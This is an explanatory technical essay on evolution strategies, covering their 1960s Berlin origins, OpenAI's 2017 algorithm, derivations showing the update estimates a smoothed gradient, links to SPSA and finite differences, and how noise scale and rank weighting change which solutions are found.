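# Are evolution strategies gradient estimation or natural selection?

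## What evolution strategies do and what is disputed

An evolution strategy (ES) improves a set of numbers by trial and error. It makes random changes to the numbers, measures how well each changed version performs, and moves the numbers towards the changes that helped. Students in Berlin devised the first evolution strategies in the 1960s for wind tunnel experiments. In 2017 the AI company OpenAI used a later form to train neural networks to make a simulated human figure walk and to play Atari video games. It did this without backpropagation, the calculation used in almost all other neural network training.

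The method has two descriptions, and its inventors used both. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced evolution strategies as search procedures inspired by natural evolution, with generations, mutations and fitness. A few paragraphs later they wrote the update down as an estimate of a gradient, which is the quantity that ordinary training uses. In OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), the company's post about the same work, the researchers told readers that ES "has very little to do with biological evolution". Judging that remark takes some knowledge of what the algorithm does and of where its name came from. (In today's argument "ES" usually means the 2017 algorithm and its close variants, and seldom the Berlin originals.)

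### Parameters, reward and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. OpenAI estimates that a typical network for playing a game has about a million of them. The network takes the pixels of the screen as input and outputs a probability for each permitted move (up, down or neither in Pong). The designer supplies a reward, a number that measures how well the play went. Training searches for parameters that produce a high total reward over an episode, such as one game.

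We can picture each possible setting of the parameters as a place in a landscape, with the reward as its height. The gradient at a place is the direction in which the ground rises fastest, together with the steepness in that direction. For many tasks, a computer can calculate the gradient exactly. When a network learns to recognise handwritten digits, its error on a labelled image is a known, smooth function of its parameters, and backpropagation works from output to input to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by repeatedly calculating the gradient from a sample of the data and taking a small step that lowers the error. Reversing the sign lets the same procedure raise a reward.

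This recipe fails for games because the reward depends on what the game does with the moves, and the programmer usually has no formula for the game that can be differentiated. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a standard solution called policy gradient methods (a "policy" is the rule that turns situations into actions). The network experiments only through its actions, which it picks at random according to its own probabilities. The computer records what happened, then uses backpropagation through the network alone to make the moves that preceded good outcomes more likely.

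One could also experiment on the parameters. The simplest way is finite differences, which means changing one parameter slightly, playing again, and measuring the difference in score. But a network with a million parameters would need a million and one measurements for a single estimate of the gradient. An ES also experiments on the parameters, but it changes all of them at once.

### One update, step by step

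The algorithm takes a network and three settings. The population size N is the number of altered networks it tests for each update. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each parameter. The learning rate α controls how far each update moves the network's parameters.

1. Draw N vectors of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a normal distribution. Each vector has one entry for every parameter.
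2. Make N perturbed copies of the network by adding σ times one noise vector to the current parameters θ. The literature also calls these copies offspring or pseudo-offspring.
3. Run each copy for an episode and note its total reward, F₁ to F_N.
4. Multiply each noise vector by the reward of its copy, add up the results, and divide by Nσ.
5. Move the current parameters by α times that average, and throw all the copies away.

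In one line:

θ_new = θ + α · (1 / Nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)

In a toy example, a network has two parameters, at 0.50 and −0.20, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001. The algorithm tests two copies, one with noise (1, 0.5) and the other with the opposite noise (−1, −0.5), which puts them at (0.60, −0.15) and (0.40, −0.25). If they earn rewards of 3 and 1, the reward-weighted noise adds up to (2, 1). Dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives (10, 5), and multiplying by α moves the network by (0.01, 0.005) to (0.51, −0.195). The network has moved a tenth of the way to the better copy, so it now matches neither of the copies tested. If the two had earned the same reward, their contributions would have cancelled and the network would not have moved.

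Salimans and colleagues used opposite pairs like these, always testing a noise vector together with its negative, because this makes the estimate less erratic. They also replaced the raw rewards with ranks so that one unusually high score could not dominate the average, and they shrank the parameters a little at each update to keep them from growing very large compared with the noise.

Their main novelty was a way to reduce communication between machines. In ordinary distributed training, machines must send each other whole gradients, which can mean millions of numbers per message. An ES can avoid this because the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence of random numbers. If every machine (a "worker") has every other worker's seed, it can regenerate all the noise vectors itself. The only other information it needs is each copy's reward, so each worker runs its own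 copy, broadcasts that one number, receives one from each of the others, and computes the same update as they do.

A weakness of the method is that it needs the noise to change what the network does. On some Atari games, the randomly perturbed copies tended to take one fixed action whatever was on the screen, which gave almost no information about which direction was better. Salimans and colleagues addressed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and made its early behaviour more sensitive to small differences in the image. This did not help everywhere. OpenAI noted that in Montezuma's Revenge, random actions occasionally lead a player to the first key, but a random network is very unlikely to get there.

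### The results of 2017

The best-known result concerns 3D Humanoid, a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The network receives the positions of a jointed figure's limbs and must output the joint forces that make it walk. On a single machine with 18 processor cores, the ES took about 11 hours to train the network, which Salimans and colleagues considered comparable to reinforcement learning. On 80 machines with 1,440 cores, it took about 10 minutes. Using 80 times the hardware cut the time about 66-fold. ES scales this well because the workers need to exchange very little data, so the speedup is not evidence that ES learns more from each trial.

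On Atari, the team compared ES with A3C, a reinforcement learning method from 2016. They used ES to train networks on 51 games for about an hour each, using 720 cores, and compared the final scores with A3C's published results after a day of training. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Some scores differed greatly in both directions. ES scored 11,200 on Kangaroo against A3C's 106, but 9.5 on Breakout against A3C's 551.6. ES used about three times as many frames of play (1 billion against 320 million) but roughly the same total computation, because it skips backpropagation and does not train a second network to predict future reward.

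On robot control tasks, ES matched the final score of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method, with less than a third as much data as TRPO for swimming, but it needed seven to eight times as much for hopping and two-legged walking. ES does much worse when exact gradients are available. In preliminary tests on handwritten digits, OpenAI found it up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

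The behaviour of the trained networks suggests more about what kind of method ES is than these scores do, since a gradient estimator and a selection procedure could both tie with A3C. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards. Salimans and colleagues wrote that such gaits never appear with TRPO, and took this as a sign that ES explores in a qualitatively different way. *Back to Basics* (2018), a follow-up with an even simpler ES, reports similar behaviour on Atari, where the ES learned to exploit the environment in some games and did much better than traditional reinforcement learning, but got stuck in poor solutions in others.

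The odd gaits might be due solely to where the noise is added. TRPO and A3C add it to the actions, while ES adds it to the parameters and runs each perturbed copy for a whole episode, so each copy behaves consistently throughout. Comparing ES with a policy gradient method also leaves open how ES compares with SGD on a task where both can run, because ES and policy gradient methods both work without an exact gradient.

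### From picking winners to a weighted sum

*Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces the name to students at the Technical University of Berlin, among them Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel himself, who wanted to find shapes with low drag by experiment. The decisive test, in June 1964, used a jointed plate in turbulent air. The students' first rule was to change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. Their second was to keep the new setting if it was no worse than the old one, and otherwise go back. This procedure beat both a method that adjusted one variable at a time and a method that followed an approximate gradient. The students saw the first rule as resembling mutation and the second as "survival of the fittest" taken literally.

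This simplest form compares one parent with one offspring. Later versions produced many offspring and kept the best few as the next parents. Some selected from parents and offspring together, while others selected only from the offspring, even when a discarded parent was better. Beyer and Schwefel liken this selection to animal or plant breeding. In all these forms, the individuals that the algorithm discards contribute nothing further to the search.

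The dispute over gradients is nearly as old as the method. Schwefel's diploma thesis of March 1965, which *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* summarises, already compared the ES with a strategy that climbs by finite differences. On a curved test surface, the two behaved alike as long as the steps were small enough for finite differences to be valid. With much larger steps, the ES was up to ten times faster, although beyond some step size it got stuck. This result may not carry over to the ES of 2017, because Schwefel's version accepted or rejected a single offspring and did no averaging. Still, the size of the random changes determined whether the two methods behaved alike, and it matters in the present dispute too.

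Some of the classical evolution strategies that Beyer and Schwefel describe create one new parent by averaging the parameters of the best offspring. In one of their examples, each of the four best offspring is worse than the parent, but the mean of the four is better than the parent. The harmful parts of the four mutations point in different directions and largely cancel, while the helpful parts point the same way. So the idea of starting the next generation from a point that no tested individual occupied was around well before OpenAI took up the method.

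The larger change came in 2008, when Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues argued in *Natural Evolution Strategies* that discarding the low scorers wastes information, because a bad result is also evidence about which way to go. They still sampled at random, but instead of selecting the best samples, they summed over all of them, weighted by fitness, and derived that sum as an estimate of the gradient of expected fitness. In a longer paper with the same title, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) represented the population as a probability distribution over possible solutions, with a centre and a spread that are both adjusted at each update. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit in adapting the spread, σ, during training, so they fixed it and updated only the centre.

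The genetic algorithm (GA), which John Holland developed separately in Ann Arbor, stayed closer to biological evolution. A GA keeps the best-scoring networks as parents, discards the rest, and fills the next generation with altered versions of the parents, often after crossover, which mixes the parameters of two of them. A network that does well therefore passes on all or much of its parameters. In the 2017 ES, a perturbed copy that does well adds weight to one direction in an average, and the algorithm then deletes it along with the other copies.

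### What is in dispute

People who argue over whether ES is "really" evolution tend to run together three questions that could have different answers.

One dispute is mathematical, about whether the update estimates a gradient and, if so, of what function. OpenAI's researchers described the update for a population of 100 as equivalent to finite differences along 100 random directions. But the update climbs the smoothed objective, which is the average reward of all the perturbed copies around the current parameters. This objective may have a different slope from the reward at the current parameters, and the size of the difference depends on σ.

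Even if ES provably estimates a gradient, it could still reach different solutions from SGD, because it uses few, noisy samples and scores the whole neighbourhood of a network. For instance, it might favour networks that are robust to perturbation, meaning that they keep most of their reward when their parameters change at random. Only experiments that run both methods on the same task can show whether such differences are large or trivial.

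The third question is whether the word "evolutionary" reflects a similarity to natural selection that would matter for drives, which are stable tendencies to pursue something, such as survival or resources, across many situations. In natural selection, heritable differences affect how many descendants the members of a population leave, and this process has produced many animals that work hard to stay alive. If ES shares the features of natural selection that produced this result, there is some reason to expect self-preservation more from networks trained with ES than from networks trained with SGD. The name is no reason to expect this if it was chosen only because two rules for wind tunnel experiments reminded some students of evolution in 1964.

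## Why the update estimates a gradient

The gradient reading of ES rests on a short calculation about the smoothed objective, the average reward of the perturbed copies. In symbols, it is J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], where F is the reward, ε is the noise vector, and E stands for the average over all possible ε. The calculation shows that

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) ε] / σ

where ∇ means "gradient of". The right-hand side is the algorithm's reward-weighted average of the noise, divided by σ, except that the algorithm averages over N noise vectors and the formula averages over all of them. Each update therefore contains random error, but the error averages out to zero. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

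### The derivation

With a single parameter, the perturbed copies form a cloud of points along a line, dense near θ and thinner further out. J is the average height of the ground under the cloud. Moving the cloud slightly to the right leaves the ground unchanged but puts more of the cloud over places on the right and less over places on the left. To find the slope of J, we therefore need to know how the cloud's density changes as its centre moves, but not how the ground slopes.

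1. Write z for the parameters of a copy and p(z) for the density of the cloud at z. Then J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz.
2. Moving the centre θ changes p but not F, so ∇J(θ) = ∫ F(z) ∇p(z) dz.
3. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original function divided by its value, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Putting this into the integral gives ∇J(θ) = ∫ F(z) ∇log p(z) p(z) dz, which is the average of F ∇log p over the cloud.
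4. For a normal distribution, log p(z) is −|z − θ|² / 2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ) / σ². Since z − θ = σε, this equals ε/σ.
5. Replacing ∇log p by ε/σ in the average gives the formula above.

Wierstra and colleagues call the third step the "log-likelihood trick", which policy gradient methods also use. REINFORCE, an early example from 1992, applies it to the probabilities of an agent's actions. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that ES is REINFORCE for an agent whose only action is to choose a whole set of parameters.

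No step in the derivation differentiates F, so the reward can have jumps. For example, suppose the reward is 1 when a single parameter is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so SGD would have no useful gradient to follow. But the average reward of a cloud of copies rises smoothly as the cloud crosses zero. With σ = 0.1 and the cloud centred at the jump, the slope of that average is about 4.

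### From weighted noise to finite differences

The formula does not yet look like finite differences, because it multiplies the noise by the whole reward and not by a change in reward. But the noise averages zero, and so does the noise multiplied by any constant. The reward of the unperturbed network, F(θ), does not depend on ε, so subtracting it leaves the expectation unchanged:

∇J(θ) = E[ ((F(θ + σε) − F(θ)) / σ) ε ]

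The fraction is now a finite difference. It divides the change in reward between the current network and one copy by σ, which gives the rate at which the reward rises along ε. Multiplying that rate by ε gives a vector that moves the parameters towards the copy if it earns more reward than the current network, and away from it if it earns less.

When F is smooth and σ is small, the fraction is close to ε·∇F, the slope of the reward along ε. The average of (ε·∇F)ε over all noise vectors is ∇F, because the entries of ε are independent and each has variance 1. So for small σ the update estimates both the gradient of J and the gradient of F at the current parameters.

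Salimans and colleagues made this argument and concluded that ES amounts to "computing a finite difference derivative estimate in a randomly chosen direction", especially as σ becomes small. They also noted that, to save computation on very large networks, each worker can perturb only some of the parameters without changing the update formula. If every worker perturbed a single parameter, they wrote, the method would be "pure finite differences". On this account, ES and textbook finite differences differ in how many parameters they change at a time.

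This argument is about averages, and two estimators with the same average could still differ greatly on a given batch of copies. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) compares the two estimators term by term. Its finite-difference estimator also uses random directions, but it divides each change in reward by the distance between the copy and the current network, then multiplies the result by a direction of length 1. ES does not divide by the distance or subtract F(θ).

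Skipping the division hardly matters in a large network, because nearly all the copies lie at about the same distance from the current network. With d parameters, that distance averages about σ√d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7σ as d grows. For a million parameters and σ = 0.1, the average distance is about 100 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. So dividing by distance would multiply every term by nearly the same number, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. Leaving out F(θ) adds noise that averages zero and shrinks as the population grows. The convergence in the paper's title therefore requires many copies as well as many parameters.

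The proof is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It shows that two estimators agree when both test copies at a distance of σ√d, but not that either gives the gradient at the current parameters. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim agreement with that gradient only for small σ. In *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022) observe that, for any fixed step size, finite differences are a biased estimate of the gradient at θ, while ES is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J. Whether the ES estimate is biased therefore depends on which function's gradient one wants. The gap between the two gradients can be wide. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) constructs a reward for which it grows in proportion to σ√d.

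### The same estimator without the biology

Engineers, mathematicians and reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same estimator without reference to evolution. Salimans and colleagues list three of its other names: simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, parameter-exploring policy gradients, and zero-order gradient estimation.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) dates from 1992 and comes from engineering. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) compares it with ordinary finite differences, which change one variable at a time. SPSA changes all the variables at once at random, takes one measurement with those changes and another with them reversed, and estimates every component of the gradient from the difference. It needs only two measurements per estimate, regardless of the number of variables.

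One application was timing traffic signals across a road network. Spall estimated that changing one signal at a time and observing the traffic would have taken years or decades. Making small changes to all the signals at once cut this to several months. Another application was finding buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. SPSA took about 4 minutes on one set of field data, while conventional finite differences would have needed 6 to 7 hours on the same computer.

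The only difference between the original SPSA formula and ES is that, to estimate a component of the gradient, SPSA divides the difference in measurements by the random change to that variable, while ES multiplies by it. SPSA usually uses random changes of +1 and −1 (Cao, 2014, *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*), for which dividing and multiplying give the same answer. With normally distributed noise, dividing would produce enormous values whenever a change came close to zero. Malladi, Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), but kept the name SPSA. They used one pair of opposite perturbations per update to tune language models with up to 66 billion parameters. *AdaMeZO* (2026), a later method for the same purpose, uses the same two-point formula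 under the same name and treats it as unbiased when the perturbation is small enough.

Parameter-exploring policy gradients, which came from reinforcement learning in 2010, use the log-likelihood trick but vary the agent's parameters instead of its actions. Zeroth-order optimisation is the mathematical study of methods that use only a function's values, and Nesterov and Spokoiny analysed the version with normally distributed noise in 2011. Some researchers treat the names as interchangeable. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018), for example, introduces its basic method as "stochastic finite differences", commonly known as evolutionary strategies or random search.

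This history weakens any argument from the name "evolution strategy" to a biological property. If the update formula alone gave trained networks something in common with evolved animals, then a traffic-control system tuned by SPSA would have it too. ES could still have something in common with selection, because a formula can describe more than one process. The Price equation, a standard description of change under selection, has a similar form.

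### One update worked through

Suppose the reward for two parameters is F(x, y) = −x² − 4y². The reward is highest at (0, 0) and falls four times as fast in y as in x. At the current parameters, (1, 1), the reward is −5 and the true gradient is (−2, −8). With σ = 0.1, the algorithm tests two noise vectors, (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), together with their mirror images.

| Noise vector | Parameters of the copy | Reward |
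|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 1.05) | −5.62 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 0.95) | −4.42 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 1.1) | −5.7425 |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 0.9) | −4.3425 |

The first pair contributes its reward difference times its direction, which is −1.2 × (1, 0.5) = (−1.2, −0.6). The second pair contributes −1.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.7, −1.4). The sum is (−0.5, −2). Dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives the estimate (−1.25, −5), which points in the same direction as the true gradient and is 0.625 times as long.

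The direction is exact because the two noise vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so they measure the slope equally well in every direction. The estimate is too short because these vectors are shorter than average for two-dimensional normal noise. Random vectors are rarely perpendicular and equally long. If (0.5, 1) replaced (−0.5, 1), the two vectors would no longer be perpendicular, the estimate would become (−5.25, −6), and x would get far too much weight. Some versions of ES deliberately choose perpendicular directions, and *Distributed Black-Box Optimization via Error Correcting Codes* (2019) cites earlier work showing that this lowers the error.

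A method that kept only the best copy would move to (1.05, 0.9). The reward would rise from −5 to −4.3425, but x would move the wrong way, from 1 to 1.05, because the copy's good change in y outweighed its bad change in x. The weighted sum avoids this because it also includes the first pair, in which lowering x and y together raised the reward. A step of the same length along the ES estimate would reach a reward of about −4.13.

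Because ES averages over several directions, its step here does not point straight at the winning copy. If the algorithm had tested only the pair that contains the winner, its estimate would have been (3.5, −7), which lies on the line from the current parameters to the winning copy. With a single pair, ES always moves towards the better copy, as a rule that picked the winner would, but the length of its step depends on how much better that copy is.

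### How accurate the estimate is

An ES usually tests far fewer directions than the network has parameters, so its estimate is poor. How poor it is can be worked out when the reward is locally linear, meaning that the ground is an even slope over the region the copies cover. Write g for the gradient, |g| for its length, d for the number of parameters, and m for the number of independent random directions. The estimate is then

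(1/m) · [(g·ε₁)ε₁ + (g·ε₂)ε₂ + … + (g·ε_m)ε_m]

We can turn the axes so that the first one points along g. Along this axis the estimate averages |g|, the correct value. Along each of the other d − 1 axes the correct value is zero, and the estimate does average zero, but with only m samples the random terms do not cancel completely. They leave an error with variance |g|²/m on each axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the whole estimate is the squared length along g plus all these squared errors, or about

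|g|² + |g|² (d − 1)/m = |g|² (m + d − 1)/m

Malladi and colleagues prove that this is the exact average when every noise vector has length √d, which is nearly true of normally distributed noise in a large network.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it is roughly the length along g divided by the total length. Ignoring the 1, which is negligible beside d, this gives

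cosine ≈ √(m / (m + d))

For a network with a million parameters, 100 random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.01, and 10,000 directions give 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Even a million directions give only 0.71. With the same number of directions, ordinary finite differences would recover the gradient of a linear reward perfectly, because they measure the slope along each parameter exactly once.

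Real networks seem to follow the formula closely. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) reports correlations of 3.9% with 10,000 copies and 20% with 274,000, on a network with 3,274,634 parameters. The formula gives both figures if the copies came in mirrored pairs, making m 5,000 and 137,000. The paper does not state that the copies were paired, but independent copies should have given at least 5.5% and 28% if the extra noise from the missing F(θ) was small.

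Testing m randomly chosen parameters one at a time would give a typical cosine of √(m/d), almost the same as changing all the parameters at once when m is much smaller than d. Both methods are practical for a large network because they stop long before they have measured every direction. The advantage of changing all the parameters is that it has a larger effect on the reward. For the same σ, a copy with all its parameters changed typically differs in reward by about √d times as much as a copy with one parameter changed, a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. In a game with any randomness in its scores, the effect of a tiny change to one parameter would be very hard to detect.

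A cosine of 0.01 does not prevent learning. On average, the part of the update that lies along the gradient has the correct length. The sideways part is about 100 times longer, but its direction changes with each update, so it mostly cancels over many updates. But where the objective curves, a long sideways step can undo more progress than the forward step makes, so the steps have to be smaller. Malladi and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, the largest safe learning rate is m/(d + m − 1) of what SGD could use. With one pair (m = 1) and a million parameters (d = 1,000,000), that is a millionth.

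Spall's account sounds much more favourable because he compared SPSA with another method that has to estimate the gradient from measurements, which may be noisy, while Malladi and colleagues compared it with SGD, which calculates the gradient. Spall found that, under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same accuracy as one-at-a-time finite differences in the same number of updates, with 1/d of the measurements. Malladi and colleagues also found that language models learn much faster than their worst-case calculation allows, which is due to the shape of the landscape rather than the estimator.

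The cosine can also exaggerate the problem. Salimans and colleagues consider a linear model in which every input appears twice, which doubles the number of parameters without letting the model represent anything new. If the noise and learning rate are rescaled, ES learns exactly as it did before. But the doubled model has a lower cosine, because the formula counts errors in directions that don't affect the model's output. When a large network has a low cosine, most of the error might therefore be harmless, but the cosine alone isn't enough to determine whether it is.

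### Mirrored pairs and rescaled rewards

Subtracting F(θ) doesn't change the expectation, but it can change a single update substantially. In the two-parameter example, suppose the algorithm had tested only the two better copies, with rewards of −4.42 and −4.3425, and had used the raw rewards. The estimate would have been about (11.2, 32.8), which points almost exactly opposite to the true gradient of (−2, −8). Both copies improved on the current network, but because their rewards were negative, the formula would have moved the parameters away from them. Subtracting the current reward of −5 makes both values positive and gives an estimate of about (−1.26, −4.74), which is close to the estimate from all four copies.

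Mirrored sampling makes the subtraction unnecessary. When the algorithm adds up F(θ + σε)ε and −F(θ − σε)ε, anything the two rewards have in common cancels, including F(θ). The effect of curvature cancels too, because a hill that bends downwards lowers both rewards by the same amount. Allen and colleagues describe the version with F(θ) as a forward difference and the mirrored version as a central difference, which are the standard names for these two forms of finite differences. (A central difference normally includes a factor of ½. They note that OpenAI's implementation left it out, which only doubles the size of the step.)

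With mirroring, N copies explore only N/2 directions. Measuring F(θ) once and using every other run to test a new direction would be more efficient if the reward were perfectly linear and had no randomness, but few rewards are like that. Malladi and colleagues tried an estimator that needs one evaluation per update instead of two, and found it less efficient for the same total number of evaluations. Mirroring does not affect the claim that ES is unbiased, because −ε is exactly as likely as ε.

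Most implementations also rescale the rewards before computing the update, which affects the claim that the update estimates a gradient. The sample code in OpenAI's post converts rewards to z-scores by subtracting the batch's average reward from each one and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Subtracting the average changes nothing with mirrored pairs, and with independent copies it shortens the expected estimate by only 1% for a population of 100. In general, it multiplies the expected estimate by 1 − 1/N for a population of N, because each copy's own reward is part of the average.

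Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It divides every term in a batch by the same number, which changes the length of the estimate but not its direction. The four-copy example becomes about (−1.92, −7.67) instead of (−1.25, −5). On a locally linear slope, the spread of the rewards is proportional to the steepness, so the division removes the steepness from the estimate, and gentle and steep slopes produce steps of about the same size. The division also slightly changes the average direction across batches, because a batch with one extreme reward has a large standard deviation and so counts for less than other batches. This effect fades as the population grows. A z-scored ES therefore mainly estimates the direction of the gradient of J.

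Replacing rewards with ranks changes the direction of the estimate as well as its length. OpenAI's main experiments used evenly spaced ranks, such as −0.5 for the worst copy to 0.5 for the best. In the four-copy example, the rewards of −5.7425, −5.62, −4.42 and −4.3425 become −½, −⅙, ⅙ and ½. The gaps within the two pairs change from 1.2 and 1.4 to ⅓ and 1, so the pair containing the best copy dominates the sum. The estimate becomes (0.42, −2.92), which moves x the wrong way, as keeping only the best copy would.

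Four copies are an extreme case. In a large population on a linear slope, the rank-based update still points uphill on average, because a copy's rank depends only on how far uphill its noise vector points. On uneven ground it may not. With many copies, the expected rank-based update is the gradient of the chance that a copy drawn around the new centre would outscore a copy drawn around the old one. Suppose the copies all score within a point or two of each other, and that moving the centre in some direction would lower the scores of nine copies in ten by one point and raise the tenth's by a hundred. The average reward would rise by 9.1, so following the gradient of J would move the centre that way. The chance of outscoring an old copy would fall, so the rank-based update would move the centre the opposite way.

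Salimans and colleagues wanted roughly this behaviour, since they had adopted ranks to limit the effect of outliers. They also found that ES with ranks fell into local optima less often early in training. Wierstra and colleagues, who had introduced ranks to these methods, wanted the update to stay the same under any change to the reward scale that preserves the order of the scores, such as cubing them. But cubing the rewards can change the direction of the smoothed objective's gradient. When it does, an update that stays the same cannot be an unbiased estimate of both gradients. Zhang and colleagues used raw rewards for their measurements because they wanted the unbiased estimate, and they could do so because their task had no random episodes.

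Rank weights can also restore some of the selection that the weighted sum had replaced. The weights Wierstra and colleagues chose in 2014 rise steeply towards the best copy but are equal for every copy in the worse half of the population, so differences in performance among those copies don't affect the update.

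## What changes when the random changes are not small

The smoothed objective J approaches the reward F as σ shrinks to zero, but ES cannot run with σ at zero because all the copies would be identical. The gap between J and F depends on the shape of F, on σ and, less obviously, on the number of parameters.

### How smoothing changes a slope

To compare the two functions, we can expand the reward of one copy in powers of σ:

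F(θ + σε) = F(θ) + σ ε·∇F + (σ²/2) Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²F/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ + …

Averaging over ε removes the second term, because the noise averages zero. In the third term, products of two different entries average zero and each squared entry averages 1, which leaves only the second derivative along each parameter. Mathematicians call the sum of these the Laplacian and write it ΔF. It measures total curvature, and it is strongly negative on a sharp peak. The average is therefore

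J(θ) = F(θ) + (σ²/2) ΔF(θ) + …

and its gradient is

∇J(θ) = ∇F(θ) + (σ²/2) ∇(ΔF)(θ) + …

where the remaining terms contain σ⁴ and higher powers.

If F is quadratic, its second derivatives are the same everywhere, so ∇(ΔF) and all the later terms are zero. For the reward −x² − 4y², ΔF is −10. With σ = 0.1, J is 0.05 lower than F at every point and has exactly the same slope. The copies do worse on average than the current network, but this doesn't affect the expected update. Curvature therefore separates ES from an ordinary gradient method only if it changes from place to place.

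On a ridge that narrows as it rises, ES can move downhill while an ordinary gradient method climbs. Take F(x, y) = x − 100xy², with x above zero. Along the crest, where y = 0, the reward rises with a slope of 1, but the sides get steeper as x grows. Averaging over the copies replaces y² by y² + σ², so the slope of J along the crest is 1 − 100σ². This slope is 0.75 at σ = 0.05, zero at σ = 0.1 and −3 at σ = 0.2, where ES moves back down the ridge. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tests ES on a narrowing path of this kind, among other toy landscapes, to support its claim that ES seeks robustness to perturbation.

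### When the higher peak loses

Smoothing can also change which of two peaks is the higher. Take a single parameter and two bell-shaped peaks, one with height 1 and width 0.1, the other with height 0.8 and width 1 (the width is the standard deviation of the bell curve). Averaging a peak of height h and width w over normally distributed noise gives another bell curve with the same area, a width of √(w² + σ²) and a height of hw/√(w² + σ²). Taking each peak by itself, the heights are:

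| σ | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The order switches at a σ of about 0.076, when the noise is still narrower than the narrow peak. The expansion is no use for the last row, because its first two terms are accurate only when σ is small compared with the width of the peak. Here they give the narrow peak a value of 1 − 12.5 = −11.5.

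ES climbs J from wherever it starts, so it does not always reach the higher peak. If the two centres are 2 apart and σ is 0.5, J has no separate summit at the narrow peak, and ES moves from there to the broad peak. If they are 4 apart, J still has a small local summit at the narrow peak, and ES stays on it.

Smoothing has a gentler effect when many solutions are equally good, moving the search towards the flatter ones. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem whose simplest version asks for two numbers, y and z, that multiply to 1. The loss is half the squared error. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, so gradient descent would stay at either. But with σ = 0.1, the copies around the first pair have an average loss of 0.01, and those around the second have an average loss of 0.50. In the full problem, where y and z have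 100 entries each, gradient descent and random-direction estimates with infinitesimal steps both left the total curvature almost unchanged, while steps with σ = 0.1 steadily reduced it. The expected imbalance between y and z decays at a rate proportional to σ², so a σ ten times smaller would take a hundred times as long. Reaching a flat solution is not unique to ES, since the paper cites several studies in which SGD also drifted towards flat solutions, for different reasons.

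Some rewards have no useful gradient to approximate. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same kind of jump as the earlier one-parameter example, so ∇F is zero almost everywhere. J has a slope only because of the smoothing, so it makes little sense to call ES an approximation to ∇F here. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a bound of 2/σ² on how fast the gradient of J can change with distance. The bound holds even for this kind of reward, but it loosens quickly as σ shrinks.

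Policy gradient methods smooth the reward too. As Salimans and colleagues pointed out, they average over random actions, while ES averages over random parameters. A network trained by policy gradients can make its action probabilities sharper as it learns. But the 2017 ES keeps σ fixed, so, as Lehman and colleagues note, it cannot reduce the noise on a parameter that needs a precise setting.

### Where the copies lie in a large network

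In a large network, nearly all the copies lie about σ√d from the current parameters, whereas in one or two dimensions many land close to them. The squared distance of a copy is σ² times the sum of d squared noise entries. Each squared entry averages 1 and has variance 2, so the sum averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). The walking network that Lehman and colleagues studied has about 167,000 parameters, so the sum is 167,000, give or take about 580. Taking the square root and multiplying by their σ of 0.02 gives a distance of 8.2, give or take about 0.014, so the copies lie in a thin shell.

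In a typical copy, only about ten of the 167,000 parameters change by more than 0.08, and the copy moves only about 0.02 along any one direction fixed in advance, including the gradient. It still ends up far from the original because it moves a little in every direction at once. Whether the step counts as small therefore depends on whether the effects of these little moves add up or cancel.

On the ridge, the effects of the side directions add up. With k side directions, F = x − 100x(y₁² + … + y_k²), and the slope of J along the crest is 1 − 100kσ². One side direction flattens the ridge at σ = 0.1, while 10,000 flatten it at σ = 0.001. In general, the ridge becomes flat when σ√k reaches 0.1, and for large k, σ√k is the radius of the shell. Smoothing also flattens narrow peaks. When σ is a tenth of a peak's width, smoothing lowers the peak by about half a per cent for each direction in which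 it is narrow, so a peak that is narrow in 1,000 directions keeps only 0.7% of its height.

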